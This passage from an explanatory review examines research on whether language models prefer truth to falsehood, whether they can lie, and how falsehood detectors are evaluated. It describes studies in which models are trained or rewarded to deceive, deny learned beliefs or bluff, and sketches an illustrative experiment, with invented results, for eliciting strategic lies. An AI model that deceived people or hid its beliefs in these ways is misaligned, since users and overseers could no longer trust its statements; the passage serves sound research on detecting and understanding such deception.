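Two studies use this effect to explain how a model can outperform the experts whose work it was trained on. In a toy experiment from *Transcendence* (2024), five simulated experts labelled data with noisy versions of the correct rule. A simple model trained on their labels outperformed the experts when the experts differed enough from each other and the temperature was low. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) compares this to the wisdom of the crowd and adds that the effect occurs as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. A coherent false rule breaks this condition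 because all the wrong solutions make the same mistake.

Krestnikov's models behaved as this would suggest. He gave them 500 problems at a temperature of 0. At 86 million parameters, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained with a coherent rule. There was a gap at every size, even where the family share showed no preference. But he doesn't count the gap as evidence of a preference, since the correct answer can come first just because the wrong ones split the rest of the probability. An experimenter who saw only these answers might conclude that the model believes the correct solutions, even though its probabilities are divided between correct and wrong ones.

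### Does a more complicated falsehood lose more often?

The first version of the preprint made the bolder claim that the preference for truth grows with the number of bits needed to describe the false system. The main evidence came from corpora with several false rules, where the program picks one at random for each problem. Every rule is simple, but recording which of N rules applies takes log₂ N bits per problem. Models with 3.5 million parameters had a pair accuracy of 47 per cent with one false rule, 78 per cent with two and 88 per cent with ten.

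A model that copies the frequencies in its training data would produce the same jump. With two false rules, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.25, so the correct answer is the most likely. In the same models, the family share was 47.9 per cent with one rule, 47.8 with two and 38.7 with ten. The extra rules split the probability of the wrong answers without moving any of it to the correct one.

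Krestnikov then built a "description-length ladder" of false rules, which differ in how many constants a model must store to apply them: 1, 4, 16 or 64. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the corpus rose from 55.6 per cent on the first rung to 71.8 per cent on the last. But its share against all the possible wrong answers was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 per cent on the four rungs. Harder rules made the models less certain which wrong answer to expect, but did not make the correct answer more likely relative to the wrong answers as a whole.

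The first rung is a problem for the revised account too. It has a single false rule and one wrong answer per problem, so models should give the truth and the falsehood equal probability. Instead, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million. Splitting the probability among several wrong answers can't explain this, because there is only one, and neither can answer length, which was almost identical. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule determine whether it can compete with the truth, so it would be wrong to conclude that models never favour the truth over a consistent falsehood.

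He withdraws the claim about description length and two others from the first version. One was that models slightly prefer coherent falsehoods to the truth. Those false solutions were shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to receive higher probabilities. The other was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors. Pair accuracy had suggested this, but on the main corpus the family share is above neutral only at 86 million parameters.

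Real falsehoods also have to fit with other things that people know. When Krestnikov added steps that checked results against other kinds of problem, pair accuracy against coherent errors rose from 47 to 71 per cent in the smallest model and from 51 to about 60 in the largest. He didn't measure the family share in this experiment, so divided probability could again be the cause of the improvement.

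### A falsehood the model can predict

If description length doesn't determine the outcome, how predictable the errors are might. Krestnikov tested this with what he calls a learnable selector. The program again adds an error to the correct answer, but it now picks the error from a fixed table of ten numbers, using the last digit of one number in the problem. For 23 × 14, if the relevant digit is 3 and the table's entry for 3 is 7, the wrong answer is 322 + 7, or 329. A model can learn to predict this error from the problem. In harder versions, the choice depends on the sum of two or three last digits.

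These models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. They used the architecture of the publicly available Qwen3 models but started from random weights. Krestnikov tested them on about 2,500 problems that were not in the training data. In every row except the one for a single coherent rule, he scored the correct answer against the same family of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem. The table gives the family share in per cent, for answers of equal length.

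| How the corpus chooses the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By one coherent rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| From the table, by one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| From the table, by two digits | 48.6 | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| From the table, by three digits | 47.6 | 48.8 | – | – | – |
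| No wrong answers | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

No model learned the selector based on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, and there the correct answer scored between 53 and 56 per cent, much as it did with random errors. So the correct answer scored above neutral when the model couldn't predict the error, and below neutral when a single digit determined the error.

The low scores could mean either that the model has shifted towards the false system because that system is predictable, or that it has become less sure of the correct answer, perhaps because it learned the arithmetic less well. The finer results don't show which explanation is right. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had about 65 per cent of the probability when compared only with the table's wrong answer. If we treat the averages as one typical problem, roughly 43 per cent of the probability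 went to the correct answer, 24 per cent to the table's wrong answer and 33 per cent to other wrong answers on the list. A model that had fully adopted the false rule would be unlikely to put a third of its probability on answers that neither rule gives.

Krestnikov can't determine which reading is correct, because he saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models' weights. The corpus with random errors also contained different problems from the corpus with predictable errors, so the models may not have become equally good at arithmetic. He proposes repeating the experiment with the same problems in both corpora.

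The size of the effect may also depend on the network's design. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design, similar to GPT-2, scored 51.2 per cent against random errors, while a model of almost the same size with the Qwen3 design scored 56.8 per cent. Smaller models of the older design all scored below neutral on unseen problems, where their poor arithmetic hides any preference. The result at 86 million parameters therefore holds only on the two earlier corpora.

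Krestnikov is the only author of the preprint, and nobody seems to have replicated the work independently so far. He has published the code, the programs that generate the corpora and the results of individual runs, so others could try. He also designed the tests that overturned his own claims, which counts in his favour. After those tests, the remaining preference for the truth is five to nine percentage points over errors that the model can't predict, and little or none over most coherent false rules.

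### Two biographies of the same person

Mathematics is a special case because a model can work out the right answer to a new problem. It cannot work out where an invented person went to university, so if the corpus gives two universities equally often, neither has an advantage. To study such conflicts, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote two biographies, identical except for the university or the employer, for each of 1,000 invented people. They also added 1,000 people with one biography each.

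The researchers continued training four existing models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B) instead of training new ones from scratch. The names of the universities and companies were random words, so the facts are unlikely to have been in the pretraining data, but the models still retained all the other behaviour learned from it.

At a temperature of 0, each of the four models gave the answer from the second biography for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people, about what one would expect from random choice. The internal predictions suggest that the models did not clearly favour one answer for individual people either. Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token, to compare a model trained on both biographies with one trained on only the first. In GPT-2 XL, both models'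 predictions became steadily more certain until the fortieth of 48 layers. After that, certainty kept rising in the model trained on one biography but fell in the model trained on two, as other candidates gained probability.

Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the model's answer from the second biography to the first. They identified the attention heads (the units within a layer that carry out attention) that contributed most to the first biography's answer, and multiplied their output by five. The answer switched in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They found no set of heads that handled conflicts in general. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and that whichever circuit the prompt activates more strongly determines the answer.

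The switch shows that the model had retained the first answer while giving the second. It doesn't show that the model treated the first as true, because the researchers had chosen the heads for their contribution to that answer. They could presumably have switched answers in the other direction too. They also looked only at attention heads, although earlier research suggests that other parts of the network help recall facts.

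An experimenter can lead a model to favour one of two equally common versions of a fact by giving that version signs of reliability. *Formality is Favored* (2024) also used conflicting biographies of invented people, but wrote the two versions in different styles. According to Pham and colleagues' summary, its models favoured facts from formal, well-written text with few spelling errors. These models had also been trained on other text beforehand, and may have picked up the bias there.

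*Taken out of context* (2023) varied the reliability of named sources. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For some chatbots, the training data also included examples of their behaviour, which matched TechNews in 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent of cases, depending on the experiment, and BusinessNews in the rest. For chatbots without such examples, the models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer. The closest evidence for models trained from scratch is Joshi and colleagues' work on arithmetic, but there the model can learn what each named agent says without having to determine which is right.

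### Which answer does the model believe?

Suppose half of the sentences about Tobias Renn in a controlled corpus give his birthplace as Porto and half give it as Lyon, in the same styles and with no sources. The experimenter's list marks Porto as true, but nothing in the corpus reflects this. The experimenter can therefore tell from the list that the model could have learned either answer, but not which one it believes.

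An average over many people also won't show whether the model has settled beliefs about them. If the mean family share for birthplaces is 50 per cent, the model may give each person's two towns equal probability, and so have no settled belief about anyone. It may also have settled firmly on the true town for half of the people and on the false town for the rest. The experimenter has to calculate the share for each person separately and check that it stays about the same when the wording changes.

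If Renn's share is close to 50 per cent under every wording, neither answer is a lie. A share of 59 per cent would hardly change this. Someone who thought it 59 per cent likely that Renn came from Porto, and said Lyon, would be making a poor guess rather than saying something they believed to be false. If the share is 3 per cent, and the model also uses Lyon when it completes other sentences about Renn, it believes the false answer and could lie by saying Porto, even though Porto is true.

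The coherent false rule is harder to classify. A model trained on both this rule and the correct one gives about the same probability to the correct and incorrect results of multiplying out a bracket. In a large model, the ability to produce the correct result might be taken as a sign that the model can distinguish the true result from the false one. That inference fails here because the corpus contained equally many examples of each rule and nothing that marked one as a mistake.

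## Can such a model lie, or only be wrong?

A model can store Tobias Renn's birthplace as Porto and still answer "Lyon". That answer is a lie only if it meets three conditions, or four on stricter definitions.

To lie, the model must believe that Renn was born in Porto, meaning that it has stored this fact and still holds it true in the context where it answers. It must also assert "Renn was born in Lyon", which means putting the sentence forward as true. An actor who says that line on stage doesn't assert it, nor does someone reading it aloud from a letter. The assertion must contradict the belief. Under stricter definitions, such as the one Ren and colleagues use, the model must also intend to mislead, so it says "Lyon" to make the hearer believe it.

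Belief is hardest to check when a model may be lying, because its answers are then unreliable evidence. To get around this, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues proposed in 2023 to ask a model about a short passage, then change the passage and ask again. Suppose the passage gives Renn's birthplace as Porto and the model answers "Lyon". It may have misread the passage. But if it answers "Porto" after the birthplace is changed to Lyon, its answers depend on the passage and keep contradicting it, which Hofstätter and colleagues call lying. If the answer stays the same whatever birthplace the passage gives, the test provides no evidence of what the model believes.

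They tried the test on pretrained models that they had fine-tuned to satisfy a biased judge, which had learned to mark true answers about fruit as false and false ones as true. They report many cases, by their own account anecdotal, in which a model changed its answer so that it still contradicted the passage. One of their examples is ambiguous. When a passage said that apples are high in potassium, the model denied that they are low in it, which agrees with the passage, but then added that they are not a good source, which contradicts it. A model could also pass the test by learning to contradict whatever it reads about fruit, without trying to mislead anyone.

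### Three candidates for a lie

The model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* had memorised that Tokyo goes with Japan, but became less sure of it after a false opening such as "France Lima". If it then completes "Japan" with "Oslo", its output contradicts a fact it has stored. But in its corpus, a random attribute follows every false opening, so the model has learned to predict one. Another draw could have produced "Cairo". The model is not asserting that Oslo is the capital of Japan, just as someone reading out lottery numbers is not asserting anything. It might still count as a liar under Wang and colleagues' looser definition, because it gives the right answer in other contexts.

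In the arithmetic corpus of *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, an agent's name precedes every equation, and the model learns to give false results for untruthful agents. The evidence of a conflict is better here, because the model apparently computes both the true and the false result before it gives one.

Joshi and colleagues, however, describe the agents as having true or false beliefs about what each operator means, so the agents are not lying when they give wrong answers. An agent who takes an operator to mean subtraction writes 1 because it considers 1 correct, and a model that continues this agent's equations is predicting an honest mistake. The model may even use the agent's name to determine which meaning the operator has, much as "football" means one game in London and another in Chicago. It would then have learned two ways of using a symbol, and neither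 result would contradict a belief. Smith and colleagues raise the same possibility about models that learn to answer wrongly after a trigger, since the trigger may change which answer the model takes to be right.

To represent a liar, a corpus has to show one speaker treating something as true and saying something else. For example, a speaker might write in a diary that Renn was born in Porto, but tell an inspector in a letter that he was born in Lyon. A model could learn to predict lies from such text, but predicting a lie is not yet the same as lying.

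Neither of these models has anything to gain from a falsehood. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, gave agents such a motive. In their game, soldiers from three teams move around a map without knowing who belongs to which team. The blue team tries to rescue a general, the red team tries to find and kill him, and the green team cuts wood. In one group of agents, red soldiers received a bonus for actions that would mislead others about their team. The bonus for an action a is −log ρ, where

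ρ = π_red(a) / [π_red(a)P(red) + π_green(a)P(green) + π_blue(a)P(blue)]

Here π_red(a) is the chance that a red soldier would take action a in that situation, and P(red) is an observer's prior probability that the soldier is red. After seeing the action, an ideal observer multiplies P(red) by ρ.

Suppose a blue soldier considers a stranger 20 per cent likely to be red, 20 per cent green and 60 per cent blue, matching the proportions among the other five players in the main version of the game. If a red soldier would shoot here half the time and the others 5 per cent of the time, ρ is 0.5/0.14, or 3.6. A shot raises the suspicion from 20 to 71 per cent and lowers the red soldier's bonus by 1.3 points. If a red soldier would walk away 10 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent, ρ is 0.38. Walking away then lowers the suspicion to 8 per cent and raises the bonus by 0.96 points.

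Aitchison and colleagues report that the bonus made agents effective at deceiving others and improved their results. A red agent can see which team it is on, and its training rewarded it for misleading the others. But soldiers can only move and shoot, so a red soldier that walks past the general as if it were blue deceives without asserting anything.

### Reflex and strategy

Rewarding an agent for misleading others does not guarantee that it learns to aim at misleading them. In Aitchison and colleagues' design, one part of the network estimates what other players believe, but only to calculate this reward. The finished agent plays without that part. The rest of the network may have learned to anticipate what other players will think, or it may have picked up habits that happened to fool them during training.

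Smith and colleagues distinguish simple from strategic deception, adapting a 1986 framework for animal behaviour. A stick insect deceives predators passively because its body looks like a twig. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A dog may learn to whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining gets it into the garden. These are all simple deception. Strategic deception is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A poker player who bluffs deceives strategically, since the bluff depends on what the player expects the opponent to conclude.

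The dog and the poker player may behave alike until circumstances change. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a response rather than a plan that depends on what the owner believes. They also discuss a language model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues would expect this to be a reflex because the training was so narrow, although they say it needs investigation. There is at least as much reason to suspect a reflex in a small model that has learned only one game.

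Smith and colleagues were at first optimistic about training a known belief into a model and then training the model to deny it, but they now doubt that this avoids the difficulty of establishing what a model believes. Fine-tuning on examples changes what a model does but not necessarily what it believes, so the denials may be reflexes. Training on documents that describe an invented fact does not always produce the belief either. They cite 2025 work by Slocum and colleagues in which such training sometimes failed, especially with implausible facts. Researchers therefore have to check for the belief afterwards with the same tests they would use on any other model, and most of those tests depend on answers that a model no longer gives once it has learned to hide its belief.

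These doubts concern pretrained models. A model trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge that could make Renn's birth in Porto implausible, but it may still fail to store the fact, or lose it when it is later trained to deny it. Smith and colleagues suggest working with beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. Larger models can also provide evidence through their written reasoning, which a small model that answers at once does not produce. The models in *Did you lie?* (2026), which researchers fine-tuned from pretrained Qwen models, reason openly about their hidden behaviour and then deny it when asked.

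### Can a text predictor assert anything?

A more basic objection is that no output of a text predictor can be a lie, because training adjusts the model only to predict how the text in its corpus continues. If it writes "Renn was born in Lyon" after the name of a dishonest speaker, it has predicted that speaker correctly. After the name of an honest speaker, the same weights produce "Porto". The model addresses nobody and gains nothing if a reader believes it, so on this view only the people in the text can lie. The objection applies to belief as well, since a network that continues honest, mistaken and dishonest speakers equally well seems to contain many speakers' opinions and none of its own.

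The question about belief has a good answer. Suppose ten speakers each state the birthplaces of all 1,000 people in the invented world. Five are honest, and each of the others names the town a fixed number of places after the correct one in a list of fifty. Storing every speaker's claims separately would take 10 × 1,000 × log₂ 50, or about 56,000 bits. Storing each birthplace once, with a short rule for each speaker, would take little more than 5,600 bits. A model with limited capacity can therefore predict all ten speakers using far less storage if it keeps a single record of the birthplaces that is not tied to any speaker.

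This record may not contain the truth, because the model could store the towns that one dishonest speaker names and shift them back to predict what honest speakers say. But suppose the corpus also describes journeys, and people who travel home always arrive at their true birthplace. Renn's journeys home end in Porto whatever anyone has said about him, so the model needs his true birthplace to predict them. If changing the model's record of that birthplace changes both the journeys and the statements it predicts, we have as much reason to say it has a belief about Renn as to say the Othello model has one about E6.

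Showing that a predictor makes assertions is harder. One reply starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of belief, which Smith and colleagues adopt. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. If we extend this view to speech, a model's statements are its own when we predict them best by supposing that it believes the answer is Porto and aims to make an inspector believe it is Lyon. No further fact about an inner speaker is needed.

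The reply works only if supposing that the model has an aim helps us predict something that a simpler supposition doesn't. We can predict a pure text predictor's answers just as well by supposing that it continues the text as the speaker named in the prompt, so the aim adds nothing. Smith and colleagues describe a related problem. We usually infer someone's beliefs from their actions and desires, but a model that only converses has no actions apart from its utterances, and its desires are uncertain. So although a pure predictor can hold a belief and produce sentences that contradict it, there is little reason to call those sentences its lies. The case for calling them lies is stronger if training has made the model's sentences depend on how a listener reacts to them.

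### Bluffing and signalling games

Games can give a model a listener and a motive to deceive, and programs have long learned to bluff in them. In *Learning to Bluff* (Hurwitz and Marwala, 2007), neural networks that played cards began to bluff without being told to, which the researchers explain as a way to maximise returns. *AI Deception* (2023) lists later cases, including Meta's poker program Pluribus, which bluffed human players into folding. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which learned Stratego, a war game with hidden pieces, from scratch by playing against itself. It beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws.

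Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, has a separate "belief network" that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. When it plays against itself, researchers can check these estimates against the true pieces. But Stratego players only move pieces, so a weak piece that advances like a strong one may mislead the opponent without stating its rank. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) trained a GPT-style transformer, similar to the models in question, on simulated poker hands, but poker has the same limitation because a large bet doesn't state what cards a player holds.

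Players do make claims in Liar's Dice. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) trained agents on a version in which two players each roll two five-sided dice in secret. They measured how much a player could gain by changing strategy while the opponent's stayed fixed, and did not count lies. Counting them would be difficult, because a bid is about all the dice, including those the bidder can't see. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes the same feature in Liar's Poker, a related game in which a bid of "four 2s" refers to the digits in all hands.

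Suppose a player has no threes and no face is wild. The bid "two threes" is true only if both of the opponent's dice show a three, a 1 in 25 chance. The bidder should think it is probably false but can't be certain. "Three threes" would be impossible, so an experimenter could label that bid as a known falsehood. But both players expect false bids, and the game depends on them, so it is doubtful whether a bid counts as an assertion.

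The card game Bluff provides a more precise label. In the version that *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses, a player puts cards face down and claims that they all have the announced rank. The move counts as deceptive if at least one card doesn't match. Players can see their own cards and may put down none, so they never have to make a false claim. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), a model chooses an action and sends the other player a message about it, and the researchers compare the message with the action. Both labels would suit a small model, but both studies used pretrained language models.

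Researchers on emergent communication train agents from scratch. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) describes the basic signalling game, in which a sender sees an object and sends a message, and a receiver uses the message to pick the object from several candidates. Both receive a reward if the receiver is right, so the sender has no reason to mislead. The agents are often simple. For example, those in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) are small recurrent networks.

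Rewarding the sender for the receiver's mistakes would create a motive to lie but might destroy the language. Signals in these games have no meaning apart from how the agents use them. If a sender swaps its signals for "circle" and "square", the receiver can learn the new meanings. A lie requires words whose meaning the liar can't change alone, which requires a corpus or a community in which most statements are honest.

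None of these studies provides labelled lies from a model trained from scratch on a controlled corpus. Eight searches of the preprint server arXiv found no published model that combines an enumerated corpus, verified beliefs and a motive to lie. Such a model may still exist, because the searches did not cover the wider web, forums or news, and different search terms might have found one.

### A protocol for the world of 1,000 people

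The following design shows how an experimenter might fill this gap. It is an illustration, and all its results are invented.

The experimenter leaves the birthplaces of 100 people out of the corpus and includes those of the other 900. The corpus also describes journeys home for 400 of the 900, which always end at the true birthplace. It describes no journeys home for the other 500, who include Renn, so the model has to use their stored birthplaces to predict where such a journey would end. After training the model from scratch, the experimenter runs the tests for a stored fact on these 500 people and adds a test in which the model predicts where a journey home ends. Suppose the model passes for 450 of them. The experimenter uses only these 450 people in what follows.

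An experimenter can obtain false answers by training a model on a version of the corpus with named speakers. Honest speakers give the true town in both their diaries and their letters. Mistaken speakers give the same wrong town in both. Liars give the true town in their diaries and a wrong one, drawn at random, in their letters. The speakers write only about the 400 people whose journeys the corpus describes. The experimenter then has the model complete a liar's letter about each of the other 450 people.

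How often the model names the true town can distinguish forgetting from lying. A model that has forgotten the birthplaces and picks towns at random will name the right one about once in fifty tries, or nine times in 450. A model that uses its knowledge of the true birthplace to avoid it will almost never name it. The chance that random guesses would miss all 450 times is 0.98⁴⁵⁰, or about 1 in 9,000. If the model never names the true town in the letters but gives it in the diaries, it has learned how liars use what they know. But it is still only continuing a liar's text, so the imitation objection applies in full.

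To meet that objection, the experimenter trains a second model on a corpus with no liars or false statements. Researchers can't do this with a model pretrained on ordinary text. The second model then plays a game about the same 400 people. In each round, the model names one of two towns, such as Porto and Lyon, and an inspector, which is a simple program, chooses between them. A sign at the start of the round shows whether the model earns a reward when the inspector chooses correctly (shared interests) or wrongly (opposed interests). At first the inspector always chooses the town that the model names.

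The design borrows from *Rift* (2026), in which pretrained models play a bluffing game about facts they know and invent the false answer themselves. *Rift* pairs each lie with a cooperative round about the same fact. Qwen-7B lied about 24 of 35 facts, and Phi-3 lied about 11. The prompt told the models that they had to make the user believe something false to win, so *Rift* goes too far in claiming to fully remove the objection that researchers told the model to lie. In the game with the inspector, the model has no such instruction and would have to discover for itself that false statements are rewarded.

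The game changes the model's weights, so the experimenter has to retest the 450 facts in rounds with shared interests. Suppose 420 still pass. Judging by the tests, the model has lost the other 30, so false answers about them are not lies. Now suppose the model names the wrong town for 380 of the 420 people in rounds with opposed interests. After each statement, it also books the person a journey home. The inspector can't see the booking, and the model always earns a reward if the person arrives at their true birthplace.

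The 380 false answers can be sorted by the journey the model books. In 350 cases, the model names the wrong town to the inspector but books the journey to the right one. In 10 cases, it books the journey to the wrong town it has just named, so the sign of opposed interests may have changed what it takes to be true. In the other 20, it books a journey to neither town, which doesn't show whether it lied or was wrong. Some of the 350 may also be slips. If the model names the wrong town in 2 per cent of the rounds with shared interests, the experimenter should expect slips in about 8 of the 420 answers.

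The 350 false answers could still come from a reflex that the sign triggers. To test this, the experimenter adds doubting inspectors, who always choose the town that the model did not name, and a second sign that identifies them. If the model and a doubting inspector have shared interests, the model has to name the wrong town so that the inspector chooses the right one. If their interests are opposed, it has to name the right town to mislead the inspector. The experimenter leaves this last combination out of the training. When tested on it, a model that has learned to name the wrong town whenever it sees either sign will answer "Lyon", while one that anticipates the inspector's choice will answer "Porto". "Porto" is true and so not a lie, but it would be good evidence that the model's earlier false answers were strategic. "Lyon" would be weaker evidence of a reflex, since a small model may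 be unable to combine the two signs.

| Label | Pattern of answers | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Wrong towns even with shared interests | The model can't retrieve the fact in these tests | That no trace of the fact remains |
| Imitated lie | The true town in a liar's diary, a wrong one in the letter | The model uses the true birthplace to predict a liar | That the model asserts anything itself |
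| Changed belief | Names Lyon and books a journey to Lyon | The model acts on Lyon in that round | That it has lost Porto in other contexts |
| Lie, aim unknown | Names Lyon and books a journey to Porto | The statement conflicts with the fact the model acts on | That it names Lyon in order to mislead |
| Strategic lie | As above, and names Porto to a doubting inspector when interests are opposed | The model's statements depend on how the inspector will respond | That it would deceive anyone outside the game |

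Anyone who thinks only conscious speakers can make assertions will reject the last two labels, because no result in the table bears on consciousness. Others may object that the inspector is a program with no beliefs, so it cannot be misled. The experimenter could replace it with a second network that learns from the outcomes, but the model and the network would then need shared interests in most rounds, or the network would not learn to rely on the model's statements.

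## Do detectors of falsehood work better when every fact is known?

A detector of falsehood is a program that estimates whether a model's answer is false by examining the answer or the activations behind it. Researchers want such detectors for models whose knowledge nobody can list. A controlled corpus seems ideal for testing them first, because the experimenter already knows which answers are false. In 2024, Hron and colleagues ran such tests on the models they had trained on the knowledge graph. However, the false answers in these tests were failures of memory, and a detector that catches those well may not be able to catch a lie.

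Each model completed every pair of subject and predicate in its training data five times at a temperature of 1. An answer counted as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair in the graph, so nobody had to judge whether it was right.

### Keeping the test facts away from the detector

A detector that saw the right answer to a question during its own training can compare the model's answer with what it remembers. Its score would not measure whether the model's errors can be recognized without already knowing the answer. To prevent this, Hron and colleagues divided the knowledge graph into three sets. The language model and the detector both trained on the first set, only the language model trained on the second, and neither trained on the third. They kept all the facts about each subject in the same set because one fact can reveal another, as a date of birth reveals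 an age.

The second set is the useful one for testing, since it contains facts that the model was trained on and the detector was not. However, the study describes the split in two ways that don't quite match. Its overview of the data reserves the second set for testing detectors, but its account of the training says the researchers took the five answers to every question in the model's training data and used 90 per cent to train the detector, 5 per cent to tune it and 5 per cent to test it. The study doesn't say whether all five answers to a question were kept in the same portion. If they weren't, a detector could have learned the right answer during training and recognised it in the test.

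### Two tasks and two detectors

In the sentence task, the detector reads the subject, the predicate and the model's complete answer, and predicts whether the answer is wrong. In the token task, it uses the model's activations at each token of the answer to find where the answer goes wrong. Suppose an album's only track is "Blue Harbour" and the model writes "Blue Mountain Road". "Blue" is correct, because the right answer also begins with it. "Mountain" is the first wrong token, and the researchers dropped the tokens after it from the data.

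Hron and colleagues built two detectors for each task. One adds a new output layer to the language model and leaves the rest unchanged, which in the token task makes it a probe on the last layer. The other starts as a copy of the language model, and training adjusts all its weights. The fully retrained detectors did better on every measure. Hron and colleagues regard their performance as a rough upper limit on what teaching the model to say "I don't know" or to criticise its own answers could achieve, because a detector doesn't have to preserve the model's other abilities.

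The probes did worst on layers near the input, improved in later layers, and often got worse again just before the output. Probes on the last layer, which researchers often use, usually scored a few per cent below those on the best layer.

### Why accuracy misleads

Most of the detectors were highly accurate, and more so on the answers of larger language models. But larger models also make fewer errors, which can by itself raise a detector's accuracy. A detector that never flags anything is right 95 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of a model's answers are wrong, but only 50 per cent of the time if half of them are.

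Hron and colleagues therefore also used AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. A more lenient detector catches more wrong answers but also flags more correct ones. The curve shows precision at every level of recall, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector.

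The trend reversed for AUC-PR: the detector's score fell as the language model got larger and was trained for longer. Hron and colleagues concluded that better models make fewer errors but that the remaining ones are harder to detect. The token task had generally given higher accuracy, but the sentence task gave a higher AUC-PR.

### AUC-PR depends on how common errors are

The conclusion about larger models relies on the claim, which Hron and colleagues make explicitly, that AUC-PR does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations in the test data. That claim is wrong. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, r the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, then

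precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The detector determines r and f, but π depends on the language model. When errors become rarer, precision falls even if the detector separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, demonstrated the effect with simulated classifiers. They drew scores for 1,000 positive cases, the ones a classifier is supposed to find, and for either 1,000 or 10,000 negative cases. With equal numbers, one classifier had a precision of 75 per cent at the point where it had found half of the positives. With ten times as many negatives, its precision at that point was 25 per cent, although its scores came from the same distributions. They also point out that the AUC-PR of a classifier that scores cases at random changes with the share of positives, because the two are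 equal.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the share of answers that are wrong. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a detector set to catch a share r of the wrong answers also flags a share r⁹ of the right ones, whatever r is. Its AUROC is 0.9 for any model, but its AUC-PR varies a good deal with the share of wrong answers.

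| Share of answers that are wrong | Accuracy if the detector flags nothing | AUC-PR of random scores | AUC-PR of this detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.70 |

We should therefore expect AUC-PR to fall from small models to large ones even if their errors are equally easy to detect. The remaining errors of the larger models may still be harder to detect, but AUC-PR can't establish this. The same effect may explain why the order of the two tasks reversed. A wrong answer contributes only one wrong token, often after several correct ones, so errors are rarer among tokens than among complete answers. That raises accuracy and lowers AUC-PR even if the detector is equally good at both tasks.

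Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the varying error rates strongly affected their detectors and that they made no correction beyond using AUC-PR. They could have compared AUROC or tested every detector on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The detectors for larger models would still have had fewer errors to learn from, so a fair comparison would also need balanced training data. The result is still a practical warning, because a user who relies on a detector's flags will get more false alarms when the model is usually right.

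### False statements that look exactly like facts

A theoretical argument suggests that some errors will escape any detector. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) treat factual recall as membership testing. For each plausible claim, a model gives a confidence x between 0 and 1 that the claim is on a list of facts. Any claim not on the list counts as false. The facts follow no pattern, and false claims vastly outnumber them. The model's loss is −ln x when the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) when it isn't.

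If the model has unlimited memory, it can give every fact a confidence of 1 and everything else 0. Guo and Li ask what it should do when it can store only b bits per fact. One might expect the best model to forget some facts, or to become somewhat unsure of all claims. They prove instead that, as facts become a vanishingly small share of all claims, the best model gives every fact the same high confidence. It also gives exactly that confidence to a share q of the false claims, and gives the others a confidence of zero. The share depends only on the memory:

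q = 2⁻ᵇ

For example, suppose 1,000 of 10 million possible ticket numbers are valid. An exact list would take about 14.7 bits per ticket, but the model has only 3 bits per ticket. It could use a rule that sorts all 10 million numbers into eight groups and puts every valid ticket in the first. A random rule has a 1 in 8¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of doing this, so finding one that works would take a search through about 8¹⁰⁰⁰ rules. Identifying one of those rules takes log₂ 8¹⁰⁰⁰ = 3,000 bits, or 3 per ticket.

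The rule was chosen only for how it sorts valid tickets, so it also puts about an eighth of the invalid ones, or 1.25 million, in the first group. Suppose the model is tested on equal numbers of valid tickets and randomly drawn invalid ones. A ticket in the first group is then valid eight times out of nine, so the model minimizes its loss by giving every ticket in that group a confidence of 0.89. Its average loss is 0.20. If it had used its memory to store roughly a fifth of the valid tickets exactly, its loss would be about 0.6, not much better than the 0.69 of a model that has stored nothing about the tickets.

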